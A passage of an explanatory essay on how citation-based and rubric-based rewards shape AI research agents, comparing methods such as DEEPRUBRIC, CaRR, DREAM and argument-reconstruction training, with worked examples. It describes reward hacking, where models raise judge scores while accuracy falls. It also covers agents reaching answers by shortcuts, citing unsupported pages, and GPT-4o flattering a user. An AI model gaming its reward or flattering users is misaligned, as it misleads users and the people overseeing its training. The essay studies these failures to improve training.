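# Rewarding sound arguments rather than accurate citations in AI research agents

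## What is the difference between a well-sourced claim and a sound argument?

A deep-research agent is a language model that takes a question, searches for documents, reads them and writes a report with citations. Developers often train such agents with a score that depends partly on whether each claim matches the source it cites. This check is sensible because language models invent facts and references. But people usually want a report to reach a conclusion that no single document contains, and checking each claim against its source doesn't show whether that conclusion follows from the cited sentences or whether those sentences should be believed.

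### How a reward shapes a research agent

*Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these systems, divides the agent's work into four parts. The agent plans by splitting the question into smaller ones. It searches the web or other collections and filters the results. It keeps a working memory of its findings, which it revises and prunes. Then it writes an answer that attributes its claims to sources. The agent can repeat this loop many times, searching again when one batch of documents leaves a gap.

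Reinforcement learning is one way to make an agent better at this. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a scorer gives each answer a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The process repeats with other prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way on mathematics and coding problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a separate reward for format. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who peer-reviewed DeepSeek's paper, gives the example of a model that makes 15 guesses at a problem and is rewarded for the correct ones. If the guesses are all wrong or all right, their scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from that problem. Many developers therefore keep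 only problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80 per cent of the time, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

The reward applies to the whole answer, so every step that led to a correct result gets credit, including tangents and dead ends. Kambhampati finds it strange to train a model only on outcomes and then believe it has learned something about the process.

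DeepSeek's 1 or 0 is a verifiable reward, meaning that a mechanical check can compute it: a program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against a set of tests. A research report has no known answer to compare with. Developers therefore often use another language model as a judge. The judge reads the report and returns a verdict, commonly by going through a rubric, which is a list of criteria for that particular question. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training deep-research agents, adds up four scores:

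reward = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citation quality + 0.1 × use of search

The rubric score is the weighted share of criteria that the report satisfies, according to the judge. The citation score is computed claim by claim. The sum of the two has no separate term for whether the conclusion follows from the claims. A rubric criterion could cover this if someone wrote one and the judge could assess whether the report met it.

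Judges make mistakes, and training amplifies them. If a judge slightly favours long answers, those answers earn higher rewards and the model writes more of them. After enough rounds, the reward has gone up without any improvement in the work. This is called reward hacking, where a model raises its reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. It can happen without the model intending it. Lambert describes a related failure in OpenAI's GPT-4o, which, after an April 2025 update, told a user who claimed to feel like both a "god" and a "prophet" that this was "incredibly powerful". Training data that overvalue supportiveness can reinforce answers of that kind.

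In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a single AI judge and measured its accuracy against correct answers kept out of the training. The model's reward kept climbing while its accuracy fell. Rubrics give the judge more definite criteria but don't remove the problem. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model still learns to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, which can drift away from what the rubric was meant to capture. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, calls reward hacking the common failure in training research agents and adds that developers who release an agent typically don't release a re-runnable specification of its reward, so outsiders often cannot check what the agent learned to satisfy.

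### What a citation check establishes

A source supports a claim when the cited passage contains the same information. Suppose a report states that a bridge opened in 1932 and cites a town history. The history supports the claim only if it also gives 1932. To automate the check, a program extracts each claim with its web address, fetches the page and has a language model compare the two. Because the model has a specific text to check against, the result is much less open to dispute than a verdict on the whole report, which is why developers like it as a reward.

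But suppose the town history has the date wrong. The claim is then fully supported by its source but false. In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how a citation score handles such claims. They built 15 pairs of one true claim and one plausible false claim, each backed by its own source, then gradually replaced the true claims with the false ones. The citation score, taken from an existing benchmark called DeepResearch Bench, stayed flat even when every claim was false. Fifteen pairs is a small sample, but the result hardly depends on its size, because a procedure that compares a claim only with its own source cannot detect that the source is wrong.

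### When a conclusion follows

An argument consists of premises, a conclusion and an inference from the premises to the conclusion. It is valid if the premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. This one is valid: every bridge that opened before 1950 is due for inspection this year; our bridge opened in 1932; so our bridge is due for inspection this year. Shuffle the parts and the validity goes: every bridge that opened before 1950 is due; our bridge is due; so our bridge opened before 1950. (It might be a new bridge that a lorry hit.)

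A sound argument is a valid argument with true premises. If the inspection rule covers only bridges that opened before 1930, the original argument is still valid but not sound.

Few arguments in research reports are valid in this strict sense, and few try to be. Their premises usually make a conclusion likely, combine considerations that aren't decisive alone, or pick out the best explanation of some facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes a standard for such arguments from a 1977 textbook by the philosophers Johnson and Blair. The premises must be acceptable (true, or at least reasonable to believe), relevant (they give the conclusion some support) and sufficient (they give it enough support to warrant accepting it). Suppose inspectors examined 50 bolts from all over a bridge and found rust on 40. The conclusion that most of the bridge's bolts are rusty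 meets the standard, although it could still be false. If the inspectors had mixed up their notes with those for another bridge, the premise would be unacceptable. The fact that the bridge is green would be irrelevant. Two rusty bolts from one damp corner, truthfully reported, would be relevant but far from sufficient. People often call an argument that meets this standard "sound" as well, and a research report can hope to be sound in this looser sense.

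A mechanical check cannot settle whether evidence is sufficient. How many bolts are enough depends on how much the bolts vary and on what someone means to do with the answer. Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) make the same point about research reports in *ReportLogic*, a benchmark for the logic of such reports. Checks of facts and citations have relatively fixed criteria, but no universal line separates enough evidence from too little, or determines which steps a writer must spell out. A report can cite accurate statistics, read well, and still leave its central claims without adequate support.

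There is also the awkward fact that part of an argument is usually missing from the page. An implicit premise is one that the author does not state but the argument needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia has a nice example, from a newspaper report about a man who organised dog fights. A Humane Society co-ordinator wanted him in prison because the usual minor penalties would not be a sufficient deterrent. That argument needs two further premises, that penalties ought to deter and that prison would deter better. Someone who thinks punishment is for restitution can grant everything the co-ordinator stated and reject the conclusion. Zhao and colleagues, borrowing from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, call the link between evidence and claim a warrant. Writers often leave their warrants uncited, I suspect because—

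like the co-ordinator—they take them for granted.

### Two good citations and a weak inference

Suppose a research agent writes the following:

1. Debate training kept an AI judge accurate on competition mathematics.
2. Philosophers, too, conduct their disputes by argument.
3. Therefore, debate training will improve judgment in philosophy.

The agent cites Kenton and colleagues for the mathematics. They found that a weaker judge's verdicts stayed consistent with the known answers when a critic argued against each solution. For the philosophy, it cites *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, in which Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) hold that people make progress on philosophical questions by considering and debating arguments. A reader who checks the two references will find the premises there.

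The conclusion has no citation because it is the agent's own inference, so a check that covers only cited claims skips it. Some metrics do count uncited claims. DREAM's citation score is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the checkable claims have a citation, and how far the cited claims agree with their sources. If the conclusion counts as a checkable claim, two of the three claims have citations. Both agree with their sources, so the score is 0.8 whether or not the conclusion follows from them.

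The only link between the premises and the conclusion is that mathematics and philosophy both involve argument. The reader has to supply a premise something like "if debate training works in one field where people argue, it will work in the others". The whole argument depends on that premise, and the agent offers no evidence for it.

Differences between competition problems and philosophy give reason to doubt this conclusion. The experimenters could measure the judge's accuracy because competition problems have right answers, but philosophy has no list of right answers to check a judge against. The judge ruled on whether the final answer was correct, not on whether the reasoning was good, and judging philosophy is mostly judging the reasoning. If a critic points out a wrong step in algebra, a weak judge can redo the step, but it is much less clear what a weak judge should do when moral intuitions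 clash. Even apart from these differences, the conclusion overreaches, because the judge's accuracy in the experiment did not improve but only held steady where it would otherwise have dropped.

The conclusion may still be true, but the premises, though acceptable and somewhat relevant, are far from sufficient to support it. An analogy can be a good argument when the two cases share whatever produced the result. The agent could identify that cause (perhaps critics expose errors that a weaker judge would have missed) and then look for evidence that critics do the same in philosophy.

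An ordinary AI judge can miss flawed reasoning in a fluent report. Ben Avraham and colleagues took ten complex queries and wrote two equally fluent reports for each, one normal and one with planted flaws such as circular arguments. DeepResearch Bench's general quality score, which comes from a language-model judge, fell by only about 9 per cent on average, and the flawed report frequently scored higher. DREAM's reasoning score, for which an agent looks up outside evidence and follows a plan for testing the report, fell by about 40 per cent. The same team designed this score and planted the flaws, so the 40 per cent drop is better evidence that such flaws are detectable than of how reliably the method would catch flaws that agents produce on their own.

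### A good argument with a wrong citation

Suppose an agent writes: "In a 2026 experiment on mathematics problems, a model trained against a lone AI judge earned rising rewards while its accuracy fell. So a rising reward does not guarantee rising accuracy." This argument is sound in the strict sense, because the experiment is real and one counterexample is enough to disprove a guarantee. But the agent wrongly credits the experiment to Shi and colleagues, whose survey came out in 2025, before the experiment took place.

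This passage rightly fails a citation check because a reader who follows the reference will not find the experiment. But the error does not affect the inference, so changing the reference to Kenton and colleagues would fix it without altering the rest of the argument.

Ben Avraham and colleagues found a similar split in real agents when they scored three open-source systems with DREAM. Smolagents Open Deep Research had the best reasoning score, 69, but a citation score below 5. LangChain Open Deep Research had the best citation score, though still a low one at 16, and scored 57 on reasoning. Ranking the systems by citation score would therefore have put the best reasoner second. Three systems are too few to show how the two abilities relate in general, and Smolagents scored badly on citations mainly because it rarely gave any, rather than because it gave wrong ones.

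### Questions with no answer key

Unlike the mathematics problems in the debate experiment, much of what people would like research agents to work on does not come with answers. Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual if it has no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method for reaching one, but people can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments. Their examples include whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory, whether humans have free will and whether GPT-5 is conscious. A contested literature is a body of research whose main questions are conceptual in this sense.

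Disagreement alone is not enough. Toxicologists may disagree for years about whether a compound causes cancer while broadly agreeing on what sort of study would answer the question. It is also not enough that the answer is out of reach. Nobody will ever know what a particular Roman soldier dreamt on a particular night, but there is little to argue about.

That argument makes progress on conceptual questions is a substantive claim, and Cooper and colleagues defend it by way of another: arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob objects that the theory struggles with infinite amounts of good. Nobody needs to know whether utilitarianism is true to see that Bob's objection is a sensible one, or that it becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice had limited her claim to finite cases. The same authors rated objections to a mischievous attempt to derive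 an "ought" from an "is":

- Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
- All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
- Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid. One critic objects that the premise about what Aunt Dahlia believes already contains an "ought". This is mistaken, because reporting someone's moral belief only describes that person. Another critic correctly objects that the "ought" comes in with the premise that all her beliefs are true, which commits anyone who accepts it to her moral views. On a scale from 0 to 1, three raters gave the mistaken objection overall scores between 0 and 0.05 and the correct one between 0.95 and 1.

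Granted, the raters were three of the authors, and they picked the example. Cooper and colleagues also concede that their view is hard to justify theoretically. They point instead to philosophy, where few of the big debates have ended but both sides often recognise the same arguments as important. That is decent evidence that people can tell better arguments from worse ones, but weaker evidence that doing so brings anyone closer to the truth about the big questions.

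Some questions lack an answer only for the time being. In September 2025 Cooper and colleagues gave the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as a standard example of a question that is *not* conceptual, although nobody had proved it. The question had by then stood open for more than 160 years, but mathematicians agreed all along on what would count as an answer. Dated forecasts are pending in the same way: a prediction about 2030 gets its answer in 2030. Whether an AI system is conscious may never get an answer of that kind. (It may, if somebody devises a method that the various camps accept. What is accessible can change.)

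Research on governing and aligning advanced AI includes both questions that depend on argument and claims that can be checked. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) says that much of the work of reducing AI risk involves questions with limited empirical evidence and no practically verifiable answer, so people have to rely heavily on argument. But the field also produces forecasts that will prove right or wrong on a known date.

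A single conclusion can contain both sorts of question. Take the claim that debate training will improve judgment in philosophy. An experiment could answer the pending question of whether a model trained that way would agree more closely with expert ratings of philosophical arguments. But nobody has an answer key for checking whether the model would also be right more often about free will.

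## What do rewards for source support teach a research agent?

Even when a question has an answer key, an agent can reach the right answer by a bad route. Suppose it has to identify a Canadian public body from a string of clues that starts with a hospital charity, runs through a city, a bus station and a motorway, and ends at a scenic road. The agent can ignore the charity, guess at the city, look up the road and still name the right body. A reward of 1 for a correct answer gives this run full marks. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, show an agent doing exactly this. It wondered whether the city was Ottawa or perhaps St Paul, settled on neither, and wrote up the road. (The city was Kingston, Ontario.)

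Their remedy, Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR), scores how much of the chain the agent established from pages it cites. It applies to questions with short, known answers. *DEEPRUBRIC*'s four-part reward, described earlier, includes a citation score for full reports, which have no known answer.

### Paying for the whole chain of facts

CaRR relies on how its training questions are built. A program creates each question by taking a random walk through a database of linked people, places and organisations, then obscuring the names along the route. The answer is the last entry the walk reaches. Zhang and colleagues used 2,234 such questions from an open dataset called DeepDive.

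Before training, a language model breaks each question into single-step facts, with placeholders for the things the agent must find. For the Canadian question, the list could include:

- E1 raises money for three health organisations, including E2.
- E2 later occupied the site of a former religious college in E3.
- E3 was once a country's capital.
- E0 took over the running of E4, a scenic road, in the early 1970s.

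E0 is the answer and the other placeholders are hidden entities. The list stays fixed throughout training. Once the agent has answered, the scoring goes in three steps:

1. A judge model looks in the agent's final response for an explicit name for each placeholder. If a name is missing, every fact that contains it fails.
2. A program collects what the agent read on the pages it cites, up to 20 of them, so that citing everything in sight doesn't pay. The judge then decides whether this text fully supports each remaining fact, with the names filled in.
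3. The program links each supported fact to the names it contains, starts from the answer and follows the links. A fact that it cannot reach doesn't count.

The score is the share of the original facts that pass all three steps. Without the last step, an agent could earn credit by accurately citing any of the many charities that raise money for three health organisations, even one that has nothing to do with Kingston.

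The fact score then joins the ordinary reward for a correct answer:

reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × (fact score ÷ best fact score in the group)

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and the group is the agent's eight runs on the same question. Say a question has ten facts. A run with the right answer and eight connected facts, the most in its group, earns 1. Another with the right answer and four connected facts earns 0.85. A wrong answer earns 0, however well documented. The training algorithm, C-GRPO, makes runs that score above their group's average more likely.

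Multiplying by "correct" matters a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded facts in wrong runs too, their smaller model finished below its starting score on all four test benchmarks. If most runs in a group are wrong, a well-documented wrong answer earns an above-average reward, so training encourages it.

The team trained two versions of the Qwen3 model, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. The larger one scored as follows, in per cent of questions answered correctly, when it could handle up to 128,000 tokens (word fragments) of text:

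| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for answer only | Reward for answer and facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 20.5 | 18.9 | 24.8 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 24.7 | 26.1 | 33.3 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 54.3 | 52.0 | 57.7 |
| GAIA | 50.8 | 51.1 | 56.3 |

CaRR beat the answer-only reward by 6 points on average here, and by 8 with the smaller model. At the 64,000-token limit used in training, the gains were only 2.6 and 5.1 points, respectively. Surprisingly, training with the answer-only reward left the model worse than before on two benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts, which work well enough when the model has little room to search but fail on harder questions that need more checking.

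### Paying claim by claim

*DEEPRUBRIC* splits a report into claims, and a language-model judge scores each one for recall and precision. Recall measures whether the cited passage supports the claim, and is 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. For full support, most of the claim's information must come from the passage, and the matching parts should be "almost identical". Precision measures whether the cited passage is relevant to the claim, and is 1 if the passage contains some of the claim's key points and 0 otherwise.

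A claim without a citation gets a precision of 1 automatically. Its recall depends on whether the judge thinks it needed a citation: 0 if so, 1 if not. The two numbers combine into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0 whenever either of them is 0. Then:

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × format

The format score checks that the citations point to passages the agent retrieved and that the cited claims aren't trivially short. It also gives some credit for spreading citations through the text and for citing different sources, up to six.

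Reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's citation precision from 83.9 to 91.5 and its citation recall from 61.4 to 72.2 on a benchmark of questions about scientific literature. OpenAI Deep Research scored 77.4 and 43.1 on the same benchmark. Averaged over three report-writing benchmarks, the model scored 68.3, level with the 68.2 of DR Tulu, an earlier model of the same size whose citation reward it adapts. Its reinforcement learning took about 750 GPU hours, compared with 9,700 for DR Tulu. The comparison experiments vary the rubrics but keep the citation reward, so they don't show how much that reward contributed to these results.

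### What the agents learn

Rewards for source support teach a research agent to assert fewer facts without support. Zhang and colleagues compared agents on BrowseComp questions with about ten facts each. The agent trained only on answers named the things involved in 7.5 facts per question, but its cited pages supported 5.3, leaving 2.2 unsupported. The agent trained with CaRR, which rewards source support, named the things involved in 8.2 facts, and its cited pages supported 6.6, leaving 1.6 unsupported. The number of facts connected to the answer rose from 4.0 to 5.2, so even the better agent established only about half of the chain of facts.

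Agents rewarded for source support also take fewer shortcuts. One question asked for the nationality of a journalist whom a multilingual spy had helped with a novel. The agent rewarded only for correct answers ran out of ideas, picked an American journalist who writes spy novels, and answered "American". The CaRR agent worked through the spy, her husband, their daughter and a 2014 article to identify the journalist as Godfrey Blunden, an Australian.

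Zhang and colleagues present that run as a case of rigorous verification, which slightly overstates how strict the agent was. According to one clue, the husband had blown his cover to a group of foreign officers. The agent noticed that its source described a former acquaintance instead, but decided it could cite the page anyway and moved on. A careful judge would have withheld credit for that fact, and the judge was usually careful, agreeing with human checkers on 95 per cent of 164 facts.

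Rewards for source support also give readers reports they can check. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that every key claim should link to specific evidence because the most dangerous errors of research agents are increasingly plausible ones. Agents trained without these rewards can drop the links altogether. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a test of how agents revise their reports, 68 per cent of the reports Sonar produced after reflecting on its own work had no citations. DR Tulu had the most consistent citation quality of the agents tested.

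It is less clear whether people prefer the resulting reports. Three evaluators compared 30 pairs of reports, each with one from *DEEPRUBRIC*'s model and one from DR Tulu. By majority vote, *DEEPRUBRIC*'s model won 15 pairs and lost 7 on factual support, but won 12 and lost 8 overall. With only 30 pairs, the overall margin could easily be due to chance.

### Scoring the philosophy argument

The weak argument from the previous section is a good test case. Its two premises, one about debate training in mathematics and one about how philosophers argue, were cited, but its conclusion about debate training in philosophy was not.

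Under *DEEPRUBRIC*'s citation reward, each premise has an F1 of 1 because a relevant passage fully supports it. The conclusion's score depends on whether it needed a citation, which the published method leaves unclear. The description of the reward exempts reasoning steps, but the instructions to the judge exempt only introductions, transitions, restatements of the question and summaries of claims already cited. They require citations for concrete factual claims and comparisons. A judge could therefore exempt the conclusion, giving an average F1 of 1, or require a citation for it, giving an average of 0.67.

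For the format score, suppose that the placement of the citations earns half marks. Both citations are genuine, and two sources out of a possible six earn a third of the credit for number:

format = 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2/6 = 0.82

The citation reward is therefore 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.82 = 0.93 if the judge exempts the conclusion, and 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.82 = 0.73 if it doesn't. Now vary the ending and keep the premises:

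| How the passage ends | Citation reward |
|---|---|
| "Therefore, debate training will improve judgment in philosophy", uncited | 0.93 or 0.73 |
| "Therefore, it remains open whether debate training would help in philosophy", uncited | 0.93 or 0.73 |
| No conclusion | 0.93 |
| The original conclusion, citing a blog post that asserts it | 0.94 |

The careful conclusion scores no higher than the careless one. The highest score goes to the careless conclusion backed by a blog post, because the post adds matching wording and a third source. If the judge requires citations for conclusions, an agent would learn to leave out its own inferences or to find someone who has already stated them.

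In a real report, all this would barely affect the score. The average F1 weights every claim equally, so in a report with 100 claims the main conclusion counts as much as the date of a conference.

### What a perfect citation score can hide

Research agents often draw conclusions that don't follow from their premises. *DeepFact* (2026), which checks agents' reports claim by claim, found that 27 per cent of the claims in its test set lacked support, excluding deliberately planted errors. Some were invented or misattributed, but others were bad inferences, such as applying a global trend to one region without evidence about that region. If the agent cites a source for the global trend and leaves the regional conclusion uncited, it may still receive the full citation reward. Zhao and colleagues found that losing reports in their comparisons often asserted a cause without giving any mechanism.

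*DEEPRUBRIC*'s separate rubric score does more to reward reasoning. About 42 per cent of its criteria are "logical", meaning that the judge checks whether the report contains a particular comparison, synthesis or conclusion. These criteria reward an agent for attempting the right reasoning, but it is less clear how well they separate good attempts from bad ones. In the direct test of the rubrics, the original report scored above the corrupted one about 94 per cent of the time. The only errors planted were wrong names, dates, years and negations, so the test did not cover bad inferences.

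A reward for source support also doesn't measure the quality of the cited work. Suppose one trial with 12 volunteers finds that a supplement improves sleep, and another with 12,000 finds that it doesn't. The small trial fully supports the sentence "A trial found that the supplement improves sleep," and the support test doesn't account for the number of volunteers. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) examines an extreme version of this problem. Its test gives agents fabricated files along with access to public evidence, then checks whether the report adopts a planted false conclusion as its own. A report passes if it quotes the planted claim and rejects it. A citation reward would give the same score to a report that adopts the claim and one that rejects it, provided each described the files accurately.

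A report that cites the small trial and omits the large one still gets a perfect citation score, because the check covers only claims that appear in the report. *DEEPRUBRIC* also stops giving credit for additional sources after six, so a seventh that disagrees with the others earns nothing more. Agents may be prone to such omissions even without these rewards. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark found agents favoured evidence they saw early or repeatedly, so they could neglect a contrary study on the third page of search results.

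Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, measured one-sidedness directly. They put leading debate questions to commercial systems and called an answer one-sided if it lacked either statements in favour or statements against, so a single opposing sentence was enough to pass. In deep-research mode, GPT-5 still gave one-sided answers to 55 per cent of the questions, You.com's system to 63 per cent and Microsoft's Copilot to 95 per cent. Lopsided evidence sometimes justifies a one-sided answer, but it is unlikely to do so for 95 per cent of debate questions.

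Finally, a citation reward can penalise the kind of sentence people want from research. Suppose an agent reads six trials and writes that the larger trials found smaller benefits. Each paper reports its own size and result, and none mentions the pattern. *DEEPRUBRIC* lets a claim cite several passages and shows them to the judge together, so a good judge could work out the pattern, but the instructions call for nearly identical wording. The claim's F1 is 0.67 if the judge finds partial support and 0 if it finds none, while copying one result from one abstract earns 1. CaRR avoids the problem only because its questions break down into single-step facts.

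### Does a connected chain amount to reasoning?

CaRR's connection check looks more promising, since it scores how facts relate to the answer as well as whether each has a source. When Zhang and colleagues removed the check, their smaller model lost between 2.4 and 6.3 points on the four benchmarks. The check does capture that the facts in an argument should concern the things in question and that none should be missing.

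But two facts count as connected when they share a name, even if neither supports the other. In the philosophy argument, "debate training" links the mathematics premise to the conclusion, and "philosophy" links the other premise to it, so the argument passes. The same argument with the opposite conclusion, that debate training will *not* improve judgment in philosophy, also passes because both conclusions contain the same terms.

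This does little harm in CaRR's own setting because whoever wrote the question has already done the inferring. The answer is the only thing that fits every clue, so the agent's job is to establish the facts. When a conclusion is disputed, people may agree on every fact and still argue about what follows. The evidence also varies in strength and can support different conclusions, whereas a clue about Kingston is either true or false.

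The known answer also acts as a safeguard, because the reward is 0 when the chain leads to a wrong answer. Disputed questions have no known answer, so they lack this safeguard. The experiment in which wrong runs also earned credit for their facts suggests that its absence could be harmful, although the experiment involved one small model and questions quite unlike philosophical ones.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the structure of synthetic questions and may not carry over directly to training on open-ended ones. They did test whether the trained agent's gains carry over to writing reports, using DeepResearch Bench. The larger model scored 42.0 overall, compared with 39.3 under the answer-only reward, and 35.9 for insight, compared with 31.7. Gathering more evidence therefore seems to help with reports too. The insight score is weak evidence of better reasoning,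 though, because it comes from the same benchmark's quality score, which often gave higher scores to reports with planted flaws.

### Audits that score citations and analysis separately

Outside audits suggest that citation accuracy still needs work. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and over 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim only 39 to 77 per cent of the time. More searching lowered the support rate. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's rate fell from 79 to 17 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80 to 58. These figures may somewhat understate support, because the audit applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it was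 not meant to cover.

A report with more accurate citations isn't necessarily better in other ways. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), Gemini's research agent scored highest for comprehensiveness and averaged 111 supported citations per report, but its citations were accurate less often than Perplexity's. *ReportBench* (2025), which tests agents on writing academic surveys, found that 79 per cent of OpenAI Deep Research's cited statements matched their sources, compared with 31 per cent for o3, the model it is built on. Yet both systems found only about 3 per cent of the references they were supposed to find.

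Ben Avraham and colleagues also checked claims against outside evidence, whether or not the claims had citations. Of their three agents, LangChain's did best on citations but had the lowest factual accuracy, scoring 45 out of 100 against 58 and 55 for the others. The agents differed in many other ways, including the underlying model, so these scores don't establish that citing makes agents less accurate.

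*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced citation errors to particular components of multi-agent systems and fixed some of them. The fixes raised citation recall by 5 points and precision by 3 to 7 without lowering the quality of the reports.

Analysis is harder to measure than citations, and the most recent benchmark assesses the two differently. In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) score nine systems, including one built on GPT-6, with separate criteria for evidence and reasoning. Most of the evidence criteria apply to one report at a time, but all 98 reasoning criteria require the judge to say which of two reports on the same question does better. The combined method agreed with human preferences on 69 of 80 pairs. On 119 deliberately revised reports, it also recognised changes in quality better than scoring each report alone, with a macro-F1 (a measure of accuracy) of 64 per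 cent against 38.

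## Can a model be rewarded for laying out an argument's premises and structure?

A judge that compares two whole reports has to find the arguments, fill in what the writers left out and weigh the result, all in one verdict. Students in critical-thinking courses first rewrite an argument as numbered premises and a conclusion, adding any implicit premises, and only then ask whether the premises are true. This rewriting, called argument reconstruction, follows rules that a program can partly check, so a developer can reward a model for following them.

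An argument map, a diagram in which arrows show which claims support or attack which others, records less detail but has a wider scope. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) draw such maps by prompting a language model in steps, first to list the claims, then to identify the main conclusion, then to find the claims that bear on it, and then to find the claims that bear on those. Their maps distinguish two ways of attacking an argument. Suppose someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. One could reply that the lawn is dry, which denies the premise, or that the sprinkler ran overnight, which accepts the premise but blocks the step to the conclusion. Philosophers call the second reply an undercut. A citation check might catch the false premise in the first case, but it would miss the undercut.

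### Fourteen exercises and forty checks

Gregor Betz, of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, trains language models in both skills. His research group, CompPhil²MMAE, describes the aim of his Argunauts project as teaching models logical argument analysis and argument mapping with Argdown, a markup language for arguments. In *Argunauts Training Phase III* (July 2025), Betz reports on reinforcement learning with a version of Llama 3.1 that has 8 billion parameters. The model practises four core tasks, each starting from a short argumentative text:

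1. Annotate the text, tagging its claims and noting which ones support which.
2. Draw an argument map of it.
3. Reconstruct an argument informally, as premises and a conclusion.
4. Reconstruct an argument logically, with a formula for every line.

Programs run roughly 40 pass-or-fail checks on the answers. Many check form, such as whether the tags leave the original text intact, the Argdown syntax is correct and the formulas are well formed. A logical reconstruction must also be valid and contain no premises that the conclusion doesn't need.

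Six compound tasks require two or three analyses of the same text, and these must agree. For example, every claim on the map must match something in the reconstruction, and every arrow must correspond to an inference there. In four more tasks, the model can build on an earlier analysis, such as by turning an informal reconstruction into a logical one.

None of these checks requires a model answer, so a program can mark a reconstruction of an argument about free will as easily as one about bridges. This makes the approach attractive for contested literatures. But passing the checks is little evidence that the analysis fits the text. Betz does score whether the premises cohere with the source, but this isn't required for passing. It is one of about 40 additional "virtues", which also include short labels and dense maps.

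### Learning from answers that fail

At the start, the model fails some of these tasks every time, so an ordinary reward gives it nothing to learn from. Betz gets around this by training on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The algorithm, direct preference optimisation, makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

In his toy example, the model answers 8 × 7 with "56", "65" and "Yes". For the plain question, "56" ranks above "65". But the checks also identify the type of each mistake, so a program can add an instruction to mix up the digits, and then "65" ranks above "56". Even if the model had produced only "57", "65" and "Yes", adding an instruction to avoid non-numerical answers would yield a usable pair, with "65" ranked above "Yes".

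Suppose the model writes two bad reconstructions of an argument, one with malformed formulas and one with well-formed formulas but an invalid inference. If the prompt asks it to avoid malformed formulas, the second ranks higher. The model can then learn to write well-formed formulas before it can produce a valid argument. Betz also hopes that showing the model why an answer ranked lower will stop it from drawing too broad a lesson from an imperfect check.

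When all the first attempts at an exercise fail, the model sees the error message, writes advice as a teacher would, and revises its answer. These revisions supply more pairs, and advice that led to a better revision ranks above advice that didn't.

The mix of tasks changes as the model improves. Each round of training has 512 exercises. A tenth are split equally among the core tasks, and the rest are first assigned to the hardest task, which combines annotation, mapping and logical reconstruction. Some of a task's exercises then go to the skills it requires, in a share equal to the model's failure rate on the weakest of those skills. If a task has 100 exercises and requires two skills, which the model gets right 90 and 40 per cent of the time, the task keeps 40 exercises, the weaker skill gets 51 and the stronger one gets 9.

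### What the model learned

The model could do neither informal nor logical reconstruction at first, but it learned informal reconstruction after about 4 rounds and logical reconstruction after about 20. After about 40, it began to produce maps and annotations that agreed, though with less success. It never learned to make its annotations agree with its logical reconstructions. Its skill at a task declined when training moved to other tasks and recovered when training returned to it.

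Betz measured this progress on new texts but with the same checks, so it is mainly evidence that the model learned to pass them. He also published a conversation in which the model did much worse. He gave it a text arguing that school uniforms deter crime, based mainly on crime figures, including a 34 per cent drop in reports of assault and battery in the schools of Long Beach, California, two years after uniforms became compulsory. The model replied that the text contained no argument to map. When Betz pressed it for a reconstruction, it left out every crime figure and offered premises about bullying instead, such as that 83 per cent of teachers think a good uniform could prevent it. When he asked for a premise linking these to crime, the model added that a positive school environment contributes to a safer one.

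Betz concludes that better scores on the exercises don't translate directly into better conversations. He had no benchmark results to report at that point.

### Super PACs in logical notation

One of Betz's practice texts is about Super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Reconstructed informally, its argument is:

1. Super PACs are reshaping the election system.
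2. Super PACs greatly increase their contributors' power to choose candidates.
3. Therefore, organised moneyed interests are gaining power in the election system.

For the logical version, let *a* be the election system. R*xa* means that *x* is reshaping it, F*x* that *x* is a Super PAC, and G*x* that *x* greatly increases its contributors' power. H*a* means that moneyed interests are gaining power in the system. The premises become:

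1. ∃x (Rxa ∧ Fx): some Super PAC is reshaping the election system.
2. ∀x (Fx → Gx): every Super PAC greatly increases its contributors' power.

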